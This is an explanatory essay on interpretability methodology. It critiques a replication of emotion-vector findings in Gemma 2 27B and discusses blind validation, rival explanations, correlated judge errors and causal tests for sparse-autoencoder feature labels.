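Both of Claude's correlations fall within Gemma's 95% intervals (0.54–0.85 for valence and 0.48–0.80 for arousal), so the lower valence figure may just be sampling noise.

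Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, even though the arousal correlations are almost identical, because arousal wasn't stable across different sets of emotions and different layers, as Hollowell required of each axis. When Hollowell computed the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. Its correlation with the second component also went from 0.47 at layer 17 to −0.41 at layer 26, and became reliably positive only from layer 27.

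In a preregistered follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell (2026, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*) found that arousal moved to the third component in all six when only the 45 emotions were used. The second and third components have nearly equal variance in that case, so a small change can swap their order. The vectors do contain information about arousal, since the third component still correlated with the ratings at 0.67 or more. However, the claim that arousal is consistently the second-largest difference between emotions did not replicate.

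### How much comes from the stories

Hollowell also applied the procedure to Gemma's static embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers the model looks up for each token before any layer runs. The first component still correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, but the second correlated with arousal at only 0.18. The pattern of similarities between emotions was close to the pattern at layer 31, with a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical.

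Much of the geometry therefore reflects which words Claude chose for each emotion. Word choice is part of how text expresses emotion, so this isn't an error. But it means two models could produce similar geometries mainly because they were given stories with similar vocabulary. In the follow-up, Hollowell matched each emotion's vector from one model to its counterpart in another, using different topics for the two models. The matches were right 87–92% of the time, but matching by word counts alone, without any model, was right about 88% of the time.

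Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested the writer's influence directly in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*. They had two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, then ran both models on both sets. The highest valence correlation at any layer was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations. The highest arousal correlations were 0.17 and 0.21 on Apertus's stories, but 0.45 and 0.41 on Gemma's.

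Both models showed this difference, so it probably comes from the stories, though nine stories per emotion is a small sample. Someone who used only Apertus's stories might have concluded that these models barely represent arousal.

### Where the vectors peak

Hollowell's natural corpus combines two general text collections with two sets of conversations with AI assistants, for a total of 25.1 million tokens. For each vector, Hollowell found the token with the highest activation and classified it:

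| Highest-activating token | Vectors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 36 | 21.1% |
| Punctuation or symbol | 23 | 13.5% |
| Whitespace | 20 | 11.7% |
| Function word | 11 | 6.4% |
| Any other word | 81 | 47.4% |

52.6% of the vectors peaked on a token that expresses no concept by itself. Across each vector's 20 highest-ranked passages, 48.4% of the peaks fell on such tokens. The share of misleading peaks is probably higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the other peak words fitted their vectors' emotions.

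As a control, Hollowell tested 200 random directions. They peaked on such tokens 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors. Hollowell doesn't specify which peaks the 51.5% covers, but it matches 88 of 171, so it is probably a slightly different count of each vector's highest peak.

Hollowell concludes that emotion vectors land on meaningful words much more often than chance. The gap of 14.5 percentage points would be good evidence for this if the 171 vectors were independent, but they overlap heavily. For example, eight of ten joy vectors have exactly the same peak. If the 171 vectors carry only as much information as 60 independent ones, the gap is about twice its standard error, which is borderline. A closer control would be to shuffle the stories' emotion labels, build vectors from the shuffled groups and clean them in the same way.

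Hollowell also checked whether the vectors peak on the emotion's own name. Of the 3,420 top documents (20 per emotion), 148 contained the name, and the peak landed on it in nine, or 6.1%. That rate is low if the peak is supposed to show where the concept is, but it is far above chance. The top documents average about 1,150 tokens, so a randomly placed peak would land on a word that appears once only about 0.1% of the time. The low rate is also less surprising because the story prompt banned the emotion's name.

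### Apt passages with misleading peaks

All 36 numeral peaks come from one of the conversation datasets, which replaces people's names with markers. The vectors peaked on the digit in the marker, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", where the passage is about joy but the digit is unrelated to it.

This can happen if a token's activation is the sum of a part that depends on the passage and a part that depends on the token. Suppose a joyful passage adds 2 to every token, a digit in a name marker adds 7 and the word "overjoyed" adds 3:

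| Token | In a joyful passage | In a neutral passage |
|---|---|---|
| Digit in a name marker | 9 | 7 |
| "overjoyed" | 5 | 3 |
| Most other tokens | 2 | 0 |

The highest activation is on a digit in a joyful passage, so the label fits the passage but not the token. A digit in a neutral passage also has a higher activation than "overjoyed" in a joyful one, so some top passages may not fit the label either. Ranking passages by average activation would largely solve this. Over 20 tokens, a neutral passage with one digit would average 0.35, while any joyful passage would average at least 2. Averages also suit these vectors better because Hollowell built them from averages over whole stories.

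However, some peaks on punctuation and names may be meaningful. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that models also store a summary of a text's sentiment at such tokens. Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy on a sentiment test, and removing it only at commas caused nearly half that loss.

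Gemma processes text from left to right, so a summary can cover only the text before it. At the digit in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the model hasn't reached "overjoyed" yet, so any joy it represents there must come from earlier sentences or from a prediction. Hollowell suggests testing whether removing the emotion vectors only at punctuation, digits and similar tokens affects the model, but has not run that experiment.

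The evidence that the top passages fit their emotions is weaker than the figures on peaks. Hollowell reports that they generally fit, but gives no score. For "desperate" and "surprised", most of the top passages had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked highly for both. One reader, who knew which emotion to look for, judged that the rest fit.

Even passages that fit may not support such specific labels. The top-20 lists for sixteen fear vectors have 320 places but only 72 different peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" share 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell describes the whole group as behaving like a single racing-heart detector on these passages. This may be because the story prompt asked Claude to show emotions through bodily sensations.

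Two further results are weaker evidence for the vectors than they seem. Hollowell compared each vector's activation on its own stories with its average on natural text. Activation on the stories was higher for every vector, by at least 1.01 standard deviations of the natural-text activations, with a median of 2.08. But the vectors were made from those stories, so they should respond to them, and Hollowell acknowledges that the gap isn't independent evidence of what they mean. Some of the gap could also come from Claude's style of fiction. Measuring each vector on the stories for the other 170 emotions would help to show how much.

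Vectors with similar directions also tend to be active on the same tokens. Across all 14,535 pairs of emotions, the similarity of two vectors and the correlation between their activations agreed at 0.907 in the top-activating documents. However, two vectors that point in almost the same direction, such as "afraid" and "scared" (cosine similarity 0.987), will have almost the same activation on any text, whatever they represent. A control with meaningless vectors at the same angles to each other would show how much of the 0.907 comes from the angles alone.

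### What kind of replication this is

Hollowell changed the model but kept every setting that Sofroniew and colleagues had disclosed, including the list of emotions, the story prompt and the cleanup threshold. This makes the results comparable and meant that Hollowell could not tune those settings until the models agreed. Jeong (2026) compared the emotion geometries of five small models in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, using the same method for each, and found correlations of 0.74–0.92. According to Hollowell, Jeong also showed that differences in implementation can reduce the agreement between studies to almost zero.

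The replication is good evidence that the valence result is not peculiar to Claude. Gemma 2 27B comes from another company, was not trained as an assistant, and processed stories written by another model. But both studies used stories generated by the same model from the same prompt, so any artifact of Claude's writing could appear in both.

The replication was not blind either. Hollowell alone checked 300 sampled stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the emotion in their label, which is an easier test than choosing the emotion from a list. Hollowell also had a separate Claude session try to refute the paper's numbers. It reproduced all the numbers it could compute from the released data, but it could not compute the figures for random directions and emotion names. This kind of audit can catch calculation errors but doesn't test whether the labels are right.

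A blind replication could reveal explanations that an emotion label hides. For instance, *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that emotion vectors track a model's situation, such as having few options left or presenting finished work. It cites a case where positive emotion vectors were active while a model presented an incorrect proof. That case isn't decisive, because people are also pleased with proofs they wrongly believe. But the stories can't easily separate emotion from situation, since the prompt allowed Claude to convey emotions through the situation. Someone who hadn't seen the label "satisfied" might well describe that vector's passages as "announcing that a task is complete".

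### Making it blind

A blind version could work like this:

1. People or a different model write new stories, and readers who can't see the labels choose the emotion from a list.
2. A program replaces the vectors' names with codes and mixes in random directions and vectors built from shuffled stories.
3. For each vector, the program draws natural passages with high, medium and low average activation. It does not mark the peak tokens, because the marks would probably lead to descriptions of digits and commas.
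4. A describer who knows nothing about emotion vectors says what distinguishes the passages with high activation.
5. A judge matches each description to a line-up of candidates, which includes rivals such as "racing heart" and "finished work".

The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" share nearly all of their top passages, so it would be unfair to ask a judge to tell them apart. A better test would use broad families of emotions, such as fear, anger and joy. Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten such families. With one vector from each family and ten candidates per line-up, a judge would get four or more matches right by chance only about 1% of the time.

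Most of this would take fairly little work, because Hollowell has released the vectors and the code for rebuilding the natural corpus. Only the new stories would require running Gemma to extract vectors again. The follow-up study didn't fill the gap, since it used the same stories and postponed its test on natural text.

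## What agreement between the two routes rules out and what it leaves open

When a feature's blind description agrees with the label a researcher reached with her own prompts, the agreement is strong evidence against some rival explanations and almost no evidence against others. For example, if somebody ran that blind test and the judge matched most of the emotion vectors' descriptions to the right families, it would be hard to argue that the labels were arbitrary, but the fear vectors might still respond to racing hearts rather than fear.

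### Seven rival explanations

| Rival explanation | Effect of a blind match | Tests that can exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature separated the prompts by chance | Makes it very unlikely | New prompts, shuffled labels |
| The feature responds to the author's wording | Makes it unlikely | Prompts by other people, natural text |
| The feature responds to a co-occurring cue | Barely changes it | Text with the cue but not the concept, and the reverse |
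| The label is too vague | Little, unless the line-up has close rivals | Similar labels in the line-up, hard negatives |
| The describer writes much the same about many features | None | Random directions, shuffled descriptions, a human describer |
| The pattern exists only in the kind of text tested | None | Other corpora, including text where people will use the label |
| The feature has no causal role | None | Ablation and steering, with matched controls |

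A blind match counts against the first two explanations because the researcher neither wrote nor chose the passages. If a feature fits her ten sentences by luck, there is no reason for it to be most active on passages about doubt in novels and web pages. But novelists, like the researcher in her prompts, use "might" when they write about doubt, so a feature for the word "might" could easily pass both tests.

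### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change the researcher's mind. She multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the probability of the result if that explanation were true, and then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Intended concept | Co-occurring cue | Something unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
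| Starting probability | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of a blind match | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| **After a blind match** | **62%** | **37%** | **0.3%** |
| Chance of passing a counterexample test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **After passing both** | **93%** | **7%** | **under 0.1%** |

The match nearly rules out the possibility that the feature represents something unrelated, because a match is 40 times as likely if the feature represents the intended concept than if it represents something unrelated. The match is only weak evidence that the feature represents uncertainty rather than the word "might", because a describer who sees many passages with "might" will often write "uncertainty" anyway. The counterexample test distinguishes these two possibilities well, because a feature for "might" should be active on "you might want to close the door", where the word makes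 a suggestion. If the feature failed that test, the probability that it represents the intended concept would drop from 62% to about 27%.

More blind matches are a poor substitute because each one multiplies the odds that the feature represents the concept rather than the cue by only 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. It would take about eight independent matches to reach a 93% probability that it represents the concept.

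The result also depends on numbers the researcher has to guess. If she had started at 20% for the concept and 70% for the cue, passing both tests would bring the concept to only about 75%. The 0.1 for the cue matters even more, because it assumes that her counterexamples target the right cue. If she tests "might" while the feature responds to "I think", the feature may pass as often as a true doubt feature would, and her estimates would return to about 62% against 37%.

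### Errors that both routes share

Eight independent matches would also be hard to get, since language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models that they used as judges. A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

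equivalent number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Ten judges with r = 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to only 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

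These judges were grading or classifying text, so the figures may be different for models that describe features. Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, which should still work here. A researcher could have her describers label a few features whose meaning nobody disputes and check whether they mislabel the same ones. Choosing the most accurate models from different developers may not make them independent, because Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among accurate frontier models, including those from different providers.

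The SAE is another shared source of error. Both routes start from the same feature in the same SAE, and a different SAE might not contain it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Other features in the larger SAE were combinations of features in the smaller one. So "the doubt feature" might be three features in another SAE, or part of a broader one, and testing it on more prompts or passages would not reveal this.

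Repeating the work with a second SAE would reveal it, though the comparison needs care. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that individual features can change from one SAE to the next while the group of directions they cover together stays the same. So even if no single feature in the second SAE matches, a few may still cover doubt together.

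The model, the SAE and the describer have also learned from similar text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from that data cannot separate them. Written counterexamples can separate them, since a researcher can change one without the other, even if almost nobody would write the resulting sentence naturally.

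Finally, both routes can miss how a feature behaves in the setting where people will use its label. Developers want to monitor agents, which may work for hours, call tools and read their own earlier output. Hand-written prompts are usually a sentence or two, and describers often see passages of a few dozen tokens. A feature that tracks doubt on web pages might respond to failed commands in a long transcript. Neither route would reveal this with such short texts, so the researcher should include real agent transcripts in her corpora.

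### When the two routes disagree

With the same invented numbers, a mismatch would leave the intended concept at 28%, the cue at 45% and something unrelated at 27%. This is a substantial change, but the researcher can't tell from it what went wrong. A mismatch has four common causes, each with different signs.

**Her prompts were misleading.** The feature responds to something else that her doubtful sentences had in common, such as being written in the first person. If so, the blind description should predict the feature's activity on her prompts at least as well as "doubt" does, including on any exceptions she had dismissed as noise.

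**The corpus lacked the concept.** If almost nobody in the corpus expresses doubt, the top passages will show whatever else activates the feature slightly. She can look for this by comparing activation sizes. If the feature reaches 8 on her prompts but never exceeds 2 in the corpus, the describer probably never saw what the feature responds to most. She can then add a corpus in which doubt is common, such as advice forums.

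**The feature has several meanings.** Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the inputs that activate a neuron weakly are often very different from those that activate it most strongly. They studied image models, and SAE features may be more uniform. But if the researcher's prompts produce activations of about 3 and the top passages are all above 7, the two routes may cover different parts of the range. She can check this by getting a separate blind description of natural passages at about 3. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, which is more accurate than a single label but harder to use.

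The easiest way to check whether the describer missed the pattern is to score both "doubt" and the blind description on new natural passages. If "doubt" predicts the feature's activity much better, the describer made a mistake. If neither predicts it well, the feature more likely has several meanings, or there may be no pattern that anyone can put into words.

The researcher should check a few of her matches in the same way as the mismatches. Some matches are also mistakes, so investigating only the mismatches would bias the results in favour of the original labels.

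### Whether the feature does anything

Neither route shows that the rest of the model uses the feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests this for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions had all scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test. The neurons were active on only 64% of the test phrases that matched their descriptions, and only half of the test phrases that activated them matched their descriptions.

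For the causal test, the researchers used tasks that depend on the described concept. If a description concerns years, the model might have to complete "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the neuron's value with the value it has when the prompt names a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. They found little or no sign of such changes.

One reason may be that single neurons are too small a unit. A simple classifier using 16 randomly chosen neurons predicted where a description applied almost as well as one using the 16 neurons with the most similar descriptions (F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.73). If information about years is spread so widely, changing one neuron may have little effect.

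A weak effect can also mean that the model compensated. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that after researchers disable one component of a language model, later components partly make up for it. They compare this with zebra finches, which stop singing properly when researchers briefly silence a certain brain area but recover after permanent damage to it. They conclude that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

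*Labels that predict steering.* In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) provide more encouraging evidence. They labelled SAE features with tags people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. To match features to tags, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active and used a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common a tag is. They kept the 50 best pairs per site, then amplified each feature while Gemma 2 9B followed unrelated instructions.

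Another model rated whether the output included the topic in the tag. The features did nearly as well as prompting on this measure, but prompting was still better when the ratings also covered fluency and following instructions. On that overall score, features from several sites did about as well as fine-tuning with a small set of added weights. Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. So a label based only on when a feature is active can predict the effect of amplifying it.

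This result covers the best 50 matches per site, which mostly concern topics such as baseball. The selected features also steered better than random ones when they kept their old automatic labels, so part of the gain came from choosing good features, not better labels. Steering can show that a feature has an effect, but it may be no better than a blind match at separating a concept from its usual cue. For example, amplifying a feature for the word "might" would probably fill the output with "might", and a judge would rate the text as doubtful. So for a feature like doubt, Jørgensen and Hansen go too far in suggesting that successful steering can confirm that a label is the "ground truth".

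*Effects that vary with context.* In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) first looked for small groups of features that were active whenever a model carried out certain tasks. In one task, the prompt linked sets of trigger words to labels, and the model had to give the right label. Removing nine features together lowered its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. The comparison matters because removing any active features does some damage.

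They then removed single features in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Of 239 features linked to such tasks, only three pushed the scores in one consistent direction. They had enough data on 10,632 features linked to facts about cities, and only 25 of those did so. Most of the others had no clear pattern, so the results show that consistent effects were rare but give little evidence of what happens instead. A researcher who removes the doubt feature in one sentence shouldn't assume that removing it from the next will have the same effect.

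Descriptions of passages can also miss a feature's function altogether. Attention is the step in which a model brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some features mainly affect which earlier tokens this step draws on, a role that no summary of their top passages would mention. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found such features from the model's weights, without using any text. In the median pair at each layer they tested, removing a feature that seemed to direct a token's attention to particular earlier tokens changed that attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature did.

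In their similar test on output tokens, they chose features whose directions point towards particular tokens. Removing these features changed those tokens' scores much more than removing other features did. This result is less surprising because it partly follows from how they chose the features, but it does confirm that later layers don't cancel the effect.

The choice of prompts can also make a causal test misleading. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) re-tested a well-known circuit, a set of connected components that seems to perform a task. The task, also used in the study of first-name features, is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". According to the original account, the circuit finds the name that appears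 twice, suppresses it and outputs the other.

Nainani and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, so that both names appeared twice and the method should have failed. The whole model still gave "Mary" a higher logit than the other name, by 2.1 compared with 3.5 before. The circuit on its own gave "Mary" a larger lead of 2.7. When Mary appeared a third time, the lead was 3.2 in the circuit and only 1.2 in the model.

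The test caused this, because researchers isolate the circuit by knocking out every path outside it, which left the second "John" as the only repeated name that the relevant components could detect. They therefore always suppressed the right name. The problem could not have appeared with the original prompts, where John was the only repeated name. The components do generalise, since the full model reuses all of them on the new prompts, with some extra connections. Anyone who ablates a feature should likewise vary the prompts and check that the altered model still behaves like the original.

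### Proposals for stating claims

Several recent papers propose standards for what researchers may conclude from each kind of evidence. Joshi and colleagues use a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. **Association:** does the feature's activity go together with doubt?
2. **Intervention:** does changing the feature change how doubtful the output is, on average over some prompts?
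3. **Counterfactual:** would this particular answer have been less doubtful if the feature had been inactive?

Evidence from one level doesn't support claims at the next. Joshi and colleagues place automatic descriptions on the first level, because a good score shows only that the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. They add that even interventions cannot determine a feature's meaning precisely, and that doing so would require evidence from the third level.

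That last standard seems too strict for most purposes, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. Someone who wants to flag doubtful text needs only a reliable association on the right kind of text. Supporters of "pragmatic interpretability" go further and judge methods by measurable results instead of causal theory. Joshi and colleagues reply that theory can help predict when a method that works in one setting will fail in another. That is reasonable, but they need more examples in which the theory predicted a failure before anyone observed it.

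Lin and Liu ask for less, following the practice in economics. A paper should state whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy behind it. It should also list its assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if they were wrong. For the doubt feature, the statement might read: "This is a claim about association. We assume that our labellers can recognise doubt and that our passages resemble the text where people will use the label. If the second assumption fails, our precision figure no longer applies."

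They examined ten papers, including the one by Templeton and colleagues, and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report that none of 30 papers in a second audit had one, but the coders in that audit read only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't have known what the main texts contained. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. The evidence for a general problem is therefore weak, but the proposal doesn't depend on it much, because readers need to know a claim's assumptions however many papers omit them.

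Lin and Liu respond to three objections. Some researchers see their work as engineering, and the rule would not apply to them if they avoided causal language. Others think formal rules are premature, but the proposal doesn't prescribe a particular causal theory. The most serious objection is that authors would paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu want reviewers to reject empty ones, which may be optimistic. It would probably help more to require authors to name a specific result that would count against their claim.

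Another question is whether a finding in one model applies to others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five ways in which components of two models can correspond. They can do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, be in a similar place in the model, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of their models' weights or activations.

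Trott tested two of these on attention components that attend to the previous token, in four sizes of the Pythia model with nine training runs each. The components appeared at almost the same time in every run, after about 1,000 steps or 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied more. Trott acknowledges that this is close to the easiest possible case. The models had the same training data and similar designs, and the component is much simpler than a feature for doubt.

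Trott considers the objection that automated tools will soon make such theories unnecessary, because researchers could analyse every new model directly. Trott replies that a theory would still be needed to describe how models are alike. That may be true for science, but the objection is strong for anyone who only wants to use a label. Running the same passages and counterexamples through a second model takes little work and is much safer than assuming that the label applies there too.
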